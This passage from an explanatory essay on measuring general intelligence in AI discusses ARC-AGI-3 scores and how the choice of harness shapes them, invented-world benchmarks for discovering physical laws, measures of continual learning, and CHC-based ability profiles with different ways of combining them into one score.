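| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100.00% |

The o3 figure comes from *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). OpenAI reported Astra's 95.0%, and the foundation lists the same figure for the GPT-6 family. By mid-November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 99.09% on ARC-AGI-3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 97.72%.

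### Two scores for one model

Astra has two scores because the foundation tested it with two harnesses. A harness is the software that passes information to a model during a test, carries out its moves and manages its memory. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features from the model's developer to also preserve the model's reasoning between moves and condense long conversations.

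| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two headline figures come from different effort settings, but the gap at maximum effort is still 36 percentage points. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness at maximum effort.

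GPT-5.6 Sol probably did so badly because the official harness limited its memory. In July, OpenAI found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, which is enough for at most 42 grids of 4,096 cells each. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and condensed old material instead of deleting it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but the foundation's own tests of Astra show a similar effect.

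According to The Decoder, the foundation replied that a fair comparison needs a standard setup without provider-specific settings. The foundation also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. But the human players remembered their own reasoning from one move to the next, even though they had no notepad, so the adapter gives a model conditions closer to theirs. The Standard harness also tests whether a model can write notes that let it continue after it forgets the reasoning behind them, which is a real skill but a different one from learning a game.

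Both results depend on the harness as well as the model, because the harness determines what the model can remember. The adapter score is more relevant to a company choosing a system, since it includes features that OpenAI also uses in its products. The Standard score is better for comparing models from different developers. Comparing a score from one harness with a score from the other is misleading. TNW admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% without mentioning that the harnesses differed. With the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%.

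A harness can also contain part of the solution. Researchers at Duke University built one using a few public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but the score on another was still 0.0%. A harness whose effect depends so heavily on the game probably owes much of its success to its designers. Preserving a model's reasoning, by contrast, gives the model no information about a particular game.

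The foundation's results table does not list the harness used for each score. Its figure for GPT-6 matches the adapter result, so the scores near 100% from October and November may also come from adapters. It is therefore not safe to add them to the series of Standard scores.

### Human parity without a claim of AGI

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested at Astra's launch that people might later say AGI was created around that time, perhaps with that model. The ARC Prize Foundation called the result meaningful progress but said, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It had already said before the result that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals within a narrow format, unlike most of the real world.

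The foundation's caution fits poorly with ARC Prize's short definition of AGI as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The foundation had expected AI to need far more exploration than people, even in games it solved. It now finds that the leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand the rules.

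The fuller definition in *ARC-AGI-3* resolves the conflict, because it requires a system to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Fifty-five games are a small sample of those skills. A score near zero would be good evidence against general intelligence, provided the harness did not cause the low score, because people with no special training can play the games. A score near 100% is weaker evidence in favour, since a system could learn puzzle games quickly and other things slowly. On the Einstein test, a pass would be stronger evidence than a failure, because nearly every person would fail it.

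### Why the scores rose

The harness explains only part of the rise, since OpenAI's score rose by about 55 points on the Standard harness alone. It might explain more of the low starting point. The foundation could check this by retesting the models from the March launch with their reasoning preserved.

*ARC-AGI-2* reports that the best ARC-AGI scores stayed around 34% between 2020 and early 2024, even though language models grew more than 10,000-fold. The big gains came with models that reason at length before answering. More reasoning also helped Astra with the Standard harness, although the cost of the test fell from $38,166 at low effort to $26,098 at maximum. The amount of reasoning made little difference with the adapter. These figures do not show how much computation OpenAI used to train Astra.

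Even the cheaper adapter runs cost far more than human players. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. The foundation paid people about $13 per game they tried, before bonuses. Astra would not have reached human efficiency on a measure that included money or computing.

Training on similar puzzles is harder to rule out. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, the model wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning. ARC-AGI assigns those colours to those numbers, but the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the test. The model had evidently learned from ARC material, but because public puzzles had been available for years, this does not show how much of its score depended on that material.

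Developers could go much further without seeing the private puzzles. They could have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on its successful reasoning, millions of times over. Many private puzzles would then resemble something in the training data. Such training can greatly help a small model. The team that won the 2025 competition trained a model with 4 billion parameters on artificial puzzles, trained it further during the test, and scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2.

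Testing a system on a new version of the benchmark gives a better idea of how much it has learned to learn. The Decoder reports that the winners of the 2024 competition scored 53.5% on ARC-AGI-1 but 3% on ARC-AGI-2. Their method evidently suited the first set of puzzles much better, though the second set was also harder.

Models with similar scores on ARC-AGI-2's grid puzzles can also score very differently on ARC-AGI-3's games. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% on ARC-AGI-2 and 72.44% on ARC-AGI-3, whereas Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% and 2.55%. If both tests measured the same general ability to learn, two models so close on one should not be 70 points apart on the other. Different harnesses, training on similar games, or a greater ability to pursue a goal over many steps could each account for some of the gap.

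The ARC Prize Foundation tries to keep specially prepared systems off its official leaderboard, but it tests commercial models on their developers' servers and cannot inspect their training data. Five AI laboratories sponsor ARC-AGI-3, and the foundation has appointed an academic panel to audit its testing process. An audit of the scoring could detect favouritism, but it could not show whether a laboratory had trained a model on thousands of games that imitate those in the test.

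Astra's low action counts do not prove that it learned during play either, because a person who had spent a year on similar games would also need fewer actions than a newcomer. Its notes are better evidence. They record where objects were, how they interacted and which moves should follow, in a compact notation that the model devised as it played. But it could have become good at taking such notes through practice on similar games.

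Better perception is another possibility. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that performance on ARC-AGI-3 depends more on perception than on planning. A model has to find, among thousands of numbers, a coloured shape that a person sees at a glance. The foundation disagrees, citing Opus 4.6's success with the Duke harness and the same input format. However, that harness let the model transform the grids with programs, which might have helped it perceive them.

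Developers could separate learning from preparation by training two otherwise identical models, one with puzzle games in its training data and one without, and comparing them on hidden games. Outsiders could test an existing model on a new kind of task that its developers could not have anticipated. If the model learned as quickly as people, practice on similar tasks would be an unlikely explanation.

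### New tasks and the problem of novelty

The first version of ARC-AGI remained difficult for about five years. Models passed 90% on the second version in about 16 months and on the third in about six months. Models may be learning new kinds of task faster, or their developers may be preparing for those tasks faster.

Replacing the tasks therefore brings back part of the novelty problem. An ARC-AGI puzzle, like an Einstein test, works only if the system has not seen the answer before, and for ARC-AGI even familiarity with similar puzzles can spoil the result. But ARC-AGI-3 also measures how much experience a system needs, compares that with how much people need on the same games, and requires the system to work out the goal for itself. It uses dozens of games, so one lucky success has little effect on the score.

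The foundation looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, so low scores at launch are partly a result of selection. Even if AI surpassed people at nearly everything, a determined designer might still find a few such tasks. A low first score would then be evidence of a real weakness but not of its importance. The foundation says it aims to measure the remaining gap between AI and human abilities, so the difficulty of finding new tasks of this kind is also informative.

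A model's first score on a new format, obtained with a harness that preserves its reasoning, would be better evidence of general learning than GPT-6.2's 100% on a format that developers had known for months. The foundation is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI that improves itself. Such tests might have no fixed winning condition, in which case examiners could not compare machines with people just by counting actions.

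## Discovery in invented worlds and learning over time

Examiners can also guarantee that a discovery is new by making up the laws themselves. They program a simulated world in which, for example, gravity weakens with distance at an unfamiliar rate. They then let a system run experiments there and ask it to state the law and predict what happens in cases it has not tried. Shalyt and colleagues, among others, support using such worlds.

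No book contains the law of an invented world, so examiners can test the strongest current models without needing a training cutoff. They can also build hundreds of worlds, while there are few historical discoveries like relativity. People can take the test too, because nobody knows an invented law in advance, whereas every living physicist has learned relativity and so could not sit an Einstein test. The examiners can accept any theory that predicts correctly, including one they had not thought of, because the simulator can calculate what happens in any situation.

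### An altered law of gravity

Suppose two bodies with masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r attract each other with a force of 8m₁m₂/r^1.5. (Newton's law has r² instead of r^1.5.) A system can run six experiments in a simulator. In each one it chooses the masses and a distance of up to 4, and the simulator returns the force. It then has to predict the force at a distance of 8.

With both masses at 1, the system measures a force of 8.00 at distance 1 and 2.83 at distance 2. Newton's law would have given 2.00 for the second, so it is already out. In the third and fourth experiments the system doubles one mass and then the other, and the force doubles each time, which suggests that it depends on the product of the masses. At least three laws still fit everything:

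| Candidate law, for masses of 1 | Distance 1 | Distance 2 | Distance 4 | Distance 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/r^1.5 | 8.00 | 2.83 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| 11.31 × 2^(−r/2)/r | 8.00 | 2.83 | 0.71 | 0.09 |
| 3.31/r + 4.69/r² | 8.00 | 2.83 | 1.12 | 0.49 |

The result now depends on how the system uses its last two experiments. At a distance of 1.5, the three laws differ by less than 5%, so a slightly noisy measurement would not distinguish them. At a distance of 4, the second law is nearly 30% too low and the third is 12% too high, and the system can use its sixth experiment to repeat the measurement. A system that never tried a distance beyond 2 would have to guess, and the held-out prediction would probably reveal a wrong guess, because at a distance of 8 the largest of the three laws' predictions is more than five times the smallest.

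A system might state its answer as a potential energy, −16m₁m₂/√r, without mentioning force. This gives the same motions, so it deserves full marks. However, a long formula with many adjustable numbers could also predict well without resembling a law. A system that found the right form but wrote 9 instead of 8 would get every force 12.5% too high. Most of these benchmarks therefore mark both the stated law and the predictions. *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) scores only forecasts for new experimental conditions.

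### How well models find the law

*NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) contains 324 tasks based on altered laws from 12 areas of physics, including gravitation, refraction and heat flow. The tasks vary in the difficulty of the formula and the complexity of the system around it. If the values of constants are ignored, GPT-5 found the right formula in 72.9% of tasks overall and 29.9% in the hardest setting.

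Even a measurement noise level of 0.0001 reduced the accuracy of the smaller GPT-5-mini by 13–15%. As Zheng and colleagues increased the noise further, the model found the right formula less often, but the errors in its predictions stayed fairly stable. It was presumably submitting formulas like the wrong ones in the table above, which match the right one over the range it had tested.

Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-AutoSciLab* that NewtonBench tells the system which variables matter. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) does not give the system this information. In each of its 22 worlds, the system places particles, watches them move and has to work out why they move that way. Some worlds have forces that change over time, unseen particles or extra dimensions. To pass, the system must write a program that predicts the motion of new particles to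 within 10% on a normalised measure of error, and an explanation that scores at least 0.9 out of 1 from an AI judge using an expert-written rubric.

Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing 26.4% of worlds on one attempt and 50% within five. If every world had been equally hard, five attempts would have passed about 78% of them, so its failures were concentrated in particular worlds, mainly those with something hidden. GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions but passed fewer worlds because its explanations were more often wrong. Wiemann and colleagues think it tends to settle on a law early and then adjust the numbers in it.

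Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, found a similar gap between fit and understanding in real data. They compared pairs of formulas that different models had proposed for the same scientific problem. The formula that fitted new data better was also more scientifically valid only 53.6% of the time (counting ties as half), which is close to chance. In one nuclear physics problem, a model's best-fitting formula contained a resonance peak that does not exist.

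Huang and colleagues built their invented worlds by changing the structure of 118 published formulas, most of them obscure. For example, they added a term to a law about how the ground shakes in an earthquake. GPT-6 scored 72.5% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58.7%, while ten of the other twelve models scored between 42% and 53%. These scores are less impressive than they look, because a system can earn 50% on a problem by writing the published formula from memory, without the change. When the researchers gave the models only the variable names, Opus 5.5 reproduced 44.1% of the published formulas, the most of any model.

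Leakage can return if an invented law is too close to a real one. *PhysGym* (Chen, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) controls how much prior knowledge the system receives about each problem. *Gravity-Bench-v1* combines ordinary gravity problems with some that depart from real physics, and limits the number of observations. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) divides the model's work into four stages to find where its reasoning fails, since a correct final answer could come from recall. Invented worlds can also leak once they are public, so Wiemann and colleagues keep 11 of their 22 private.

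### Noticing that something is wrong

In all these tests, the system is told that there is a law to find. LongChang, the test in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), gives the model neither that information nor a task. It puts the model in a simulated room with balls and boxes that the model can push, throw and use to build instruments. Fourteen rooms have one altered law each, and a fifteenth has ordinary physics. A discovery counts only if the model reports the law correctly and its experiments support everything it claims.

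GPT-6 Astra made a discovery in 16.7% of runs, and the other 11 models made none. In one room, a constant force drives a red ball north, but pushing or throwing any object switches the force off for ten counts of the clock. Astra was preparing a collision when it saw the red ball start to move by itself, so it postponed the collision, measured the delay and worked out the rule. Gemini 3.7 Flash also saw the ball restart but carried on with its plan.

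Astra also designed an experiment to distinguish between two possible rules. In one room, a red ball turned blue and a blue ball turned red when they collided, and both changed back at the next collision. Either the balls were exchanging colours, or every collision turned red balls blue and blue balls red. Astra collided two red balls, and both stayed red, which only the first rule allows.

The room with ordinary physics is the kind of control that Machina Mirabilis lacked. Across all the models, the judge rejected 36.1% of reports on that room, either for claiming that a law had been altered or for explaining ordinary behaviour without enough evidence. DeepSeek's model, for instance, concluded that a grey tile had low friction because a ball rolled further on it, but the ball was already moving when the model pushed it.

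Telling Astra that laws might have changed, with a clue about the particular room, raised its discovery rate from 16.7% to 28.6%. Having to find the question itself was therefore part of the difficulty, but Astra still failed most of the time with the hint. Its lead over Claude Opus 5 is less secure. Opus 5 stated the right law in 16.7% of runs and Astra in 19.0%, a difference of about one run. The lead came from the assessment of evidence, in which the judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, accepted the support in 97.6% of Astra's reports and in none of Opus 5's. GPT-6.1 Sol comes from the same developer as Astra, so marks from people or from another company's model would be a useful check.

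The best human comparison comes from an older paper, *DISCOVERYWORLD* (Jansen, Côté and colleagues, 2024). It contains 120 tasks on eight themes, such as dating ancient objects or finding out what makes colonists on another planet ill. Eleven scientists tried the two harder levels and completed 66% of the tasks on average. The best AI agent, built on GPT-4o, completed 18% at each of those levels, but that result is two years old and is no guide to what current models can do. The scientists scored only 55% for explaining what they had found. When stuck, some of them had tried every possible setting until one worked.

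### What an invented world leaves out

In the gravity example, the system needed only mass, distance and force, and the examiners had supplied all three. Einstein had to change what physicists meant by time. A test doesn't measure that kind of discovery if the system only has to find a new formula relating existing quantities, however strange the formula is.

The hidden particles and extra dimensions of DiscoverPhysics come closer, because the system has to think of something that nobody has mentioned. But it doesn't have to invent the idea, since its training data includes plenty of physics and science fiction about dark matter and extra dimensions. Wiemann and colleagues concede that their worlds are unusual but not really novel. This problem is hard to avoid, because a designer has to write the law down before anyone can discover it, and will usually use concepts that are already in the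 training data.

Invented worlds may offer a way around this, because simple rules can have consequences that their author did not plan. In John Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have, and some patterns turned out to travel across the grid. Examiners could give a system a world like that and see whether it comes up with useful concepts for what happens there. They would have no reference answer, but they could test whether a concept makes prediction easier.

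Developers could also train their models on huge numbers of invented worlds, as they could with ARC puzzles. Wiemann and colleagues expect such training to raise scores on their benchmark, but warn that the higher scores would not be evidence of any wider improvement in scientific discovery.

### Measuring improvement

A system in an invented world learns through a series of experiments, so examiners can record how it improves as well as its final score. A learning curve shows its score after different amounts of experience. Wiemann and colleagues obtained learning curves by varying the limit on rounds of experiments. GPT-5.5 gave better explanations than Opus 4.7 when both had two, four or eight rounds, but hardly improved after four. Opus 4.7 kept improving and was ahead at 16, so the models' ranking depended on how many rounds the test allowed.

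Giving a system more time helps only if the system uses it. Yang and colleagues raised Astra's limit from 100 turns to 500, and its discovery rate fell from 16.7% to 14.3%. Astra stopped after about 40 turns under both limits, sometimes with questions still open.

Three other measures describe learning over a longer period. Regret is the total score a system loses on the way to the best score it could have had:

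regret = (s* − s₁) + (s* − s₂) + … + (s* − sₙ)

where s* is the best score and sₜ is the score in session t. ARC-AGI-3's count of actions has a similar purpose, since it penalises a slow start. Forward transfer is the help that earlier learning gives with a new task:

forward transfer = first score on the new task after earlier tasks − first score without them

Forgetting is what the system loses on an old task while learning later ones:

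forgetting = score just after learning the old task − score on it later

Suppose two systems play game A for five sessions, then game B for five, then game A once more. The best possible score is 90. A copy of system P that started with game B would score 50 in its first session, and a copy of system Q that did the same would score 10.

| | System P | System Q |
|---|---|---|
| Game A, five sessions | 50, 80, 90, 90, 90 | 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 |
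| Game B, five sessions | 50, 80, 90, 90, 90 | 30, 60, 80, 90, 90 |
| Game A again | 30 | 85 |
| Regret over the ten sessions | 100 | 300 |
| Forward transfer to game B | 0 | 20 |
| Forgetting of game A | 60 | 5 |

Both systems would score 90 if tested at the end of either game. P learns much faster, but it starts from nothing each time and loses most of what it knew. Q learns slowly, but the first game helped it with the second, and it can still play both. P would be the better choice for a single job, though Q might overtake it over a long series of related games.

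### People and programs learning new games

Games have long been the usual way to compare how quickly people and machines learn. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2017) discussed a DeepMind program that learned Atari video games from the screen. The program played each game for about 924 hours, while the professional player it was compared with had two hours of practice. On *Frostbite*, in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo, the program still scored less than a tenth of what the professional did.

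People bring prior knowledge to such games, however. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) redrew a simple game with ladders, keys and monsters so that players could no longer tell what things were, but kept the rules the same. The time people needed to finish rose from about two minutes to more than 20. Much of the human advantage came from knowing, for example, that ladders are for climbing, which in Chollet's terms is a prior.

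Tsividis and colleagues (2021) built some of this knowledge, including the ideas of objects, goals and causes, into a program that learned 90 Atari-style games about as efficiently as people did. Language models acquire much of the same knowledge from text, which may be one reason the leading models now match people's action counts on ARC-AGI-3. A fair comparison of learning speed would need games in which earlier knowledge helps neither people nor models much. Dubey and colleagues' redrawn game suggests that people would be considerably slower at those.

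### Prompt, notes and weights

A language model can keep what it learns in three places. The first is its prompt, which includes everything in the current conversation. A model that reads the result of an experiment can use it in the next step, but its parameters don't change, and what it learned is lost when the conversation ends. Tanzer and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of learning by giving models a grammar book and word list for Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers. The best model scored 44.7 out of 100 for translating from Kalamang into English and 45.8 for translating from English into Kalamang. A person who had studied the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0.

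Notes last longer because the software around the model saves them in a file and puts them into later prompts. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested structured note-taking within single investigations. A program lists the model's hypotheses, records which experiments support or contradict each one, and regularly shows the model a summary. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the program raised accuracy on NewtonBench from 46.6% to 60.9%. The share of runs in which the model recognised conflicting evidence but kept its belief fell from 15.7% to 9.5%.

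Only part of that gain came from keeping track of beliefs. The program also generates four hypotheses at a time and picks the most promising. Yu and colleagues removed its components one after another. Accuracy fell by 3.2 percentage points when they removed belief updating, by another 3.1 when they also removed a final check against the record, and by another 6.8 when they also removed the choice between hypotheses. On a set of chemistry problems, removing belief updating caused the largest drop, 11.1 points. An earlier agent that took notes had mixed results in DiscoveryWorld. On the easy tasks, it scored 34% for its explanations, compared with 25% for an agent without such notes, but it completed 28% of the tasks, compared with 38%.

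Neither study tests learning from one task to the next. Jansen and colleagues start every task afresh, and Yu and colleagues' record covers a single investigation. In *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) let models keep a file of useful lessons while they worked through a series of problems. In the Game of 24, the player must make 24 from four given numbers. GPT-4o solved about 10% of these puzzles without the file and 99% with it, because it had written and saved a short program that finds the solution. This is very large forward transfer, but the puzzles are so alike that one program solves them all.

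The third place is the model's weights. Changing them makes what the model has learned available without notes, but it can damage earlier learning because the same weights store many things. McCloskey and Cohen showed this in 1989 with a small network that learned to add one to a number. When they then trained it to add two, it quickly lost the earlier sums. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues trained a modern model on short passages, then asked it questions about them with the passages removed. It answered 33.5% correctly after training on the passages themselves and 47.0% after training on its own restatements of them. As they added more passages, its accuracy on the earlier ones declined, though less severely than in the 1989 network.

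Facts in a model's weights can also be less usable than facts in its prompt. Berglund and colleagues reported in 2023 that models trained on sentences such as "A is the composer of B" could almost never answer who composed B. The same models answered reliably when the sentence was in the prompt.

### Whether notes are enough

Hassabis regards this as one of the main gaps between current AI and general intelligence. heise online reports him saying that today's AI has a "goldfish brain", because what it finds on the internet does not change the model and is gone after the session. He also asks for "continual learning", and Bouchard (2025) writes in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI* that he sometimes seems to use that term interchangeably with "long-term memory". The terms are not equivalent, because a system can keep long-term memories in an external store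 without any change to the model itself.

One can reply to Hassabis that the filing cabinet may be enough. People rely on notebooks and libraries too, and we don't consider a physicist less able for using them. If a system does better on its hundredth task because of the first 99, and can still do the first one, it has high transfer and low forgetting, wherever it stores what it learned. Saved notes also have some advantages, since people can read and correct them, and adding one does not overwrite the others.

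The reply works best for lessons that fit into words or code, like the program for the Game of 24. It is weaker for skills that people cannot fully describe, such as riding a bicycle or perhaps a physicist's sense of which ideas are worth pursuing. A system also has to identify an old note as relevant before it can use it, which is difficult when the note comes from a seemingly unrelated problem. Longer prompts help by letting the system reread more of its notes, but it has to repeat that reading in every session.

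A series of invented worlds would be a good place to study how much this matters. Examiners could give one copy of a model its notes from a hundred worlds, train the weights of another copy on the same experience, and then test both copies on a new world and again on the first of the hundred.

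## Measuring breadth across many abilities

Passing a task shows only that a system has the abilities the task requires. A harder task usually requires more of the same abilities and still doesn't test the others. To find out whether a system is general, examiners have to test many abilities and record a score for each, which together form a profile. Most proposals for which abilities to include draw on a century of research on human intelligence.

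### The general factor

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman explained this by a general factor, now known as g, that contributes to performance on every test. In the simplest version, each test has a loading, which is its correlation with g, and

correlation between two tests = loading of one × loading of the other

Suppose vocabulary and arithmetic scores correlate at 0.56, vocabulary and puzzles at 0.48, and arithmetic and puzzles at 0.42. Loadings of 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for arithmetic and 0.6 for puzzles reproduce all three correlations. This proves little, because three loadings can usually fit three correlations. Ten tests have 45 correlations but only ten loadings, so a good fit is evidence that one factor summarises the data.

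Some tests correlate more closely with each other than g alone would predict. The Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, which guides most modern IQ tests, therefore puts two layers of abilities below g. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists 16 broad abilities, such as fluid reasoning and short-term memory, and mentions more than 80 narrow ones.

Psychologists can use a few test results to predict how someone will do on other tests, because the correlations between tests are fairly stable across people. Similar correlations may not hold among machines. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. Even among language models, the correlations depend on which models researchers include. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, point out that two studies a few months apart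 found different factors.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which many capabilities of AI models rose with the computing power used in training. A general factor among models might therefore reflect little more than their size. It could also miss a serious gap, because if every model scores zero on some ability, those scores don't vary and so can't correlate with anything.

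### Ten abilities and one total

Hendrycks and colleagues instead test each ability directly. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and derive ten abilities from CHC theory, each worth 10 points. They leave out touch and movement because they want to measure the mind, not its sensors or muscles. Their co-authors include Kevin McGrew, one of the main developers of CHC theory, and Gary Marcus.

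| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
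| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Pick out a rotated copy of a shape | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Write down speech; repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy text quickly; react to a sound | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The definition describes tasks but does not specify a set of questions. Anyone can grade a system by hand, so two graders may reach different total scores.

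GPT-5 scored zero on only one ability, long-term memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues think that users often overlook this gap because of "capability contortions", in which a strong ability compensates for a missing one. For example, a model can keep a very long conversation in its prompt, but this takes a lot of computation and fails when a task needs weeks of accumulated context. They also regard searching a database as a contortion, so it is unclear how to score a system that looks up an address in saved notes, since it would answer correctly without the kind of memory they have in mind. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* lists how to treat memory among the choices left to whoever applies the definition.

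Poor perception lowers a model's score under several headings. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, report that leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual IQ test when they received the puzzles as text, so some of their apparent weakness in reasoning was poor visual perception. About 28 of the 100 points require images or sound: all 20 for visual and auditory processing, and 8 of the 10 for working memory. A blind adult would lose all 10 points for visual processing and some of those for working memory, but these losses are a poor reason to deny that the person is generally intelligent.

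In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Current models would probably score well above GPT-5's total of 57. In on-the-spot reasoning, for example, GPT-5 lost three points, all for inferring rules from examples or feedback. ARC-AGI tests a similar ability, and models have since come close to full marks on that test.

Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, wrote with Hiscott that ordinary engineering could probably close every gap except memory storage, which would need a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models. He gave a 50% chance that a publicly released model would score above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later added that newer models had made him more confident. But a model could score 95 with only half marks for storage.

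### How the total is calculated

Suppose two systems have profiles of ten abilities, each scored from 0 to 100. The even system scores 64 on everything. The uneven one scores 71 on nine abilities and 1 on the tenth. Their arithmetic means are the same, but other ways of combining the scores separate them:

| Method | Calculation | Even system | Uneven system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | Add the scores and divide by 10 | 64 | 64 |
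| Geometric mean | Multiply the scores and take the tenth root | 64 | 46 |
| Harmonic mean | Divide 10 by the sum of 1/score | 64 | 9 |
| Minimum | Take the lowest score | 64 | 1 |

With the arithmetic mean, a gain of ten points on one ability makes up for a loss of ten on any other. With the geometric mean, doubling one score makes up for halving another, so an improvement from 1 to 2 counts as much as one from 40 to 80. The harmonic mean penalises low scores even more. With the minimum, the overall score is the lowest score, so improving any other ability does not change it.

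The right choice depends on how real tasks combine abilities. Each score can be read as a percentage chance of success. If every job needed just one ability, and all ten were needed equally often, both systems would complete 64% of jobs, which matches the arithmetic mean. If every job needed all ten in turn, the even system would succeed about 1.2% of the time (0.64¹⁰) and the uneven one about 0.05%. Most jobs presumably fall in between.

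Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues against the arithmetic mean because abilities depend on one another and a weak component can limit a whole system. He uses a formula that covers all four methods:

combined score = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10]^(1/p)

Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean and −1 the harmonic mean. The result approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the minimum as p becomes very negative. Fourati averages the combined score over all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-4 7% and GPT-5 24%. (He starts from a total of 58 for GPT-5, one point above the current version of *A Definition of AGI*.)

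A score of zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive floor. His floor of one millionth gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%, but a floor of one hundredth would give about 39%, even though no memory test could distinguish the two floors.

Fourati supports his measure by noting that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2. This is weak support because his measure and ARC-AGI-2 test different things. A model with full marks on nine abilities and zero for memory storage would get about 38% on his measure, but it could do very well on ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles don't require remembering anything from one day to the next.

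Human cases don't clearly favour a strict rule either. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could no longer form most new long-term memories. He scored 112 on an IQ test two years later, but he needed care for the rest of his life. Whether he still had general intelligence depends on whether the term refers to reasoning or to the ability to manage everyday life.

The weights are as debatable as the method. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) takes its domains from the same CHC theory but gives half the total to sensorimotor ability. A system with no body and full marks on every mental ability would score 50% under that weighting and 100% under the one used by Hendrycks and colleagues. They accept that their weights are one choice among many, and say they made them equal to emphasise breadth. They also warn that a system could score 90% and still have complete amnesia, so they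 recommend publishing the whole profile with the total. The profile is a good solution for comparing systems, but their definition of AGI as a score of 100% avoids the problem only because full marks allow no weakness.

### Levels and percentiles

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and other researchers at Google DeepMind proposed grading AI systems on performance and generality. As *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises these "levels of AGI", a Competent system matches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, an Expert system the 90th and a Virtuoso system the 99th, and a Superhuman system outperforms everyone. AlphaGo counts as a narrow Virtuoso system. The general systems of about 2024 reached only Emerging, the level below Competent.

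The scheme avoids adding unlike scores together, but "most tasks" is vague. A system could fail completely at some tasks and still be rated Competent, though it would not meet Hassabis's standard, which requires all human cognitive abilities. *Stop treating \`AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes Morris and colleagues' definition of generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level. A range can vary in width, yet the scheme has only two categories, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel made this criticism in 2025 and proposed five degrees of generality, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied they are.

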